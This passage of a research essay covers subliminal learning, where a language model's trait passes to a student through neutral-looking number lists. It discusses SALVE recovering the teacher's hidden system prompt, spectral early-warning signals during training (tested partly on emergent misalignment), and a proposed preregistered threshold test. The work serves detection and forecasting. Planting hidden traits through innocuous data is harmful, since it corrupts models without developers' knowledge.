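Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to tell whether a trait is missing from the data or only from the student, when the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt. They keep the model's weights fixed and vary the prompt s. For data from a teacher with prompt s*, the expected loss is

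L(s) = H + E_x[D_KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))]

where H is the teacher's average entropy and does not depend on s. The divergence is zero at s = s* and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. In principle, then, enough data identify the teacher's prompt.

A small amount of data may be enough to identify the teacher's prompt. On number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers, the average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.516 with the default one. If these are losses per token, a hundred tokens are typically about e^10.6, or 40,000, times as likely under the teacher's prompt as under the default. Ruling out similar prompts takes more data, but 10,000 lists should be enough.

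Finding the prompt is harder than recognising it. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first learns a soft prompt, a set of vectors used in place of words. It then has the model put these vectors into words and keeps the sentences that lower the loss. SALVE's prompts named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while those from seven standard methods never did.

SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had almost no effect on students built on two Llama-3 models. Hu and colleagues then changed how they trained those students, either by adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt or by training only the embedding matrix. The students now showed the preference, so the trait was already in the data.

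This resembles the gap in committee machines between what the data determine and what an efficient algorithm can find, but the comparison is imperfect. Physicists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can close the gap in committee machines, whereas here one training recipe failed and SALVE succeeded on the same data with a modest amount of computing. Searching over prompts also has different solutions from searching over weights. The teacher's prompt is the only prompt that fits the data perfectly, but many settings of the weights might reproduce the number lists without any love of cats. A student whose weights are trained on data that identify the prompt therefore need not acquire the trait.

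In Qwen2.5-7B there was no visible gap. When Hu and colleagues diluted the teacher's lists with neutral ones, students began to show the preference at about the same dilution where SALVE began to name the animal. For that model, SALVE could help forecast whether a trait will transfer. For the Llama-3 students under standard training, it would raise a false alarm, though a developer might still want to know that the trait could appear under a different training recipe.

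SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector rather than a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but SALVE selected a different prompt. A steering vector may have no close equivalent in words.

### Warnings during training

Once training is under way, a developer can look for signs that a change is approaching. Suppose an order parameter m follows the slope of the free energy

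F(m) = am²/2 + m⁴/4

downhill. While a is positive, m returns to zero after a small disturbance in a time of about 1/a. As a falls from 1 to 0.01, recovery becomes a hundred times slower, and the variance of random fluctuations also grows about a hundredfold. At a = 0 the old state loses its stability. This is critical slowing down, and it gives notice of a second-order transition before m has moved.

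In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer look for a related signal in a model's losses on a fixed set of probe examples. They compute the covariance matrix of those losses over a sliding window of training steps. Their warning signal, the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of its eigenvalues. If four probe losses fluctuate independently and equally, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of zero. If the losses start to move together, the eigenvalues might become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with a variance of 2.43.

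Hennick and Corlouer prove that the signal gives early warning of second-order transitions. They tested it on deep linear networks, grokking, emergent misalignment and the formation of induction heads (circuits that continue repeated patterns). According to *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, a post that explains the work, nearly all the tests used transitions whose location was already known. The tests therefore don't measure how often the signal would raise a false alarm. A commenter on the post asks whether one eigenvalue would also grow much larger than the others when a model learns a skill gradually. It probably would, since many losses would also move together when a linear student learns one strong direction.

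Jumps, or first-order transitions, are harder to detect than kinks because the old state can remain stable right up to the change, so recovery need not slow down at all. The post allows for exceptions, such as transitions that start from a small seed of the new state. But the binary perceptron's jump to perfect generalisation is first-order, and that is the kind of jump a developer would most want to know about. Experience outside machine learning is also mixed. *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (2025) notes that early signs vary much more in high-dimensional systems than near simple bifurcations. Its neural classifiers performed inconsistently on new data when distinguishing abrupt transitions from continuous ones.

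The method also works only if some of the probe examples depend on the trait, so the developer has to suspect the right trait beforehand. And the signal from their losses exists only once a run has started. A developer might use it to decide when to stop, but can't use it to predict before training whether a transition will occur or how much data it will take.

### A threshold published in advance

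None of these studies published a critical value and then checked it on new students. Such a test could use the three Qwen2.5 models from Yanagisawa and colleagues' study, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each size, the forecasters would use only the teacher, the original weights and a sample of number lists to calculate N*, the number of lists at which a student should have acquired half of the trait. They would publish N* with a margin of error and fix the learning rate, adapter rank and number of epochs. If they expected a kink in the curve, they would also state the number of lists at which it should first rise above zero.

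Another team would then train 20 students for each combination of five amounts of data and the three sizes, or 300 students in total, plus controls. Each student should get newly generated lists, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the data matters much more than the seed for training. Twenty students trained on the same lists could agree closely and still give a misleading estimate of the onset.

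The table gives the two accounts' predictions for the share of the trait in the student, measured on a scale without a cut-off, such as log-odds. The gradual column uses Chen and colleagues' curve, and the last column describes a jump in a very large model.

| Number of lists | Gradual transfer | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| N*/4 | 20% | Near zero |
| N*/2 | 33% | Near zero |
| N* | 50% | Some students near zero, others near 100% |
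| 2N* | 67% | Near 100% |
| 4N* | 80% | Near 100% |

The jump would be less sharp in real models, so comparing model sizes matters as much as any single curve. If the width of the rise were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, it would be about 2.2 times as wide in the smallest model as in the largest. Twenty students per point might be just enough to detect the difference.

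The forecast should also be more accurate than either assuming that nothing will transfer or extrapolating in a straight line from a pilot run at N*/8. If students at N*/4 already have about a fifth of the trait at all three sizes, there is no threshold to forecast in this setting. An accurate estimate of N* would still help a developer decide how much of the teacher's data to use.
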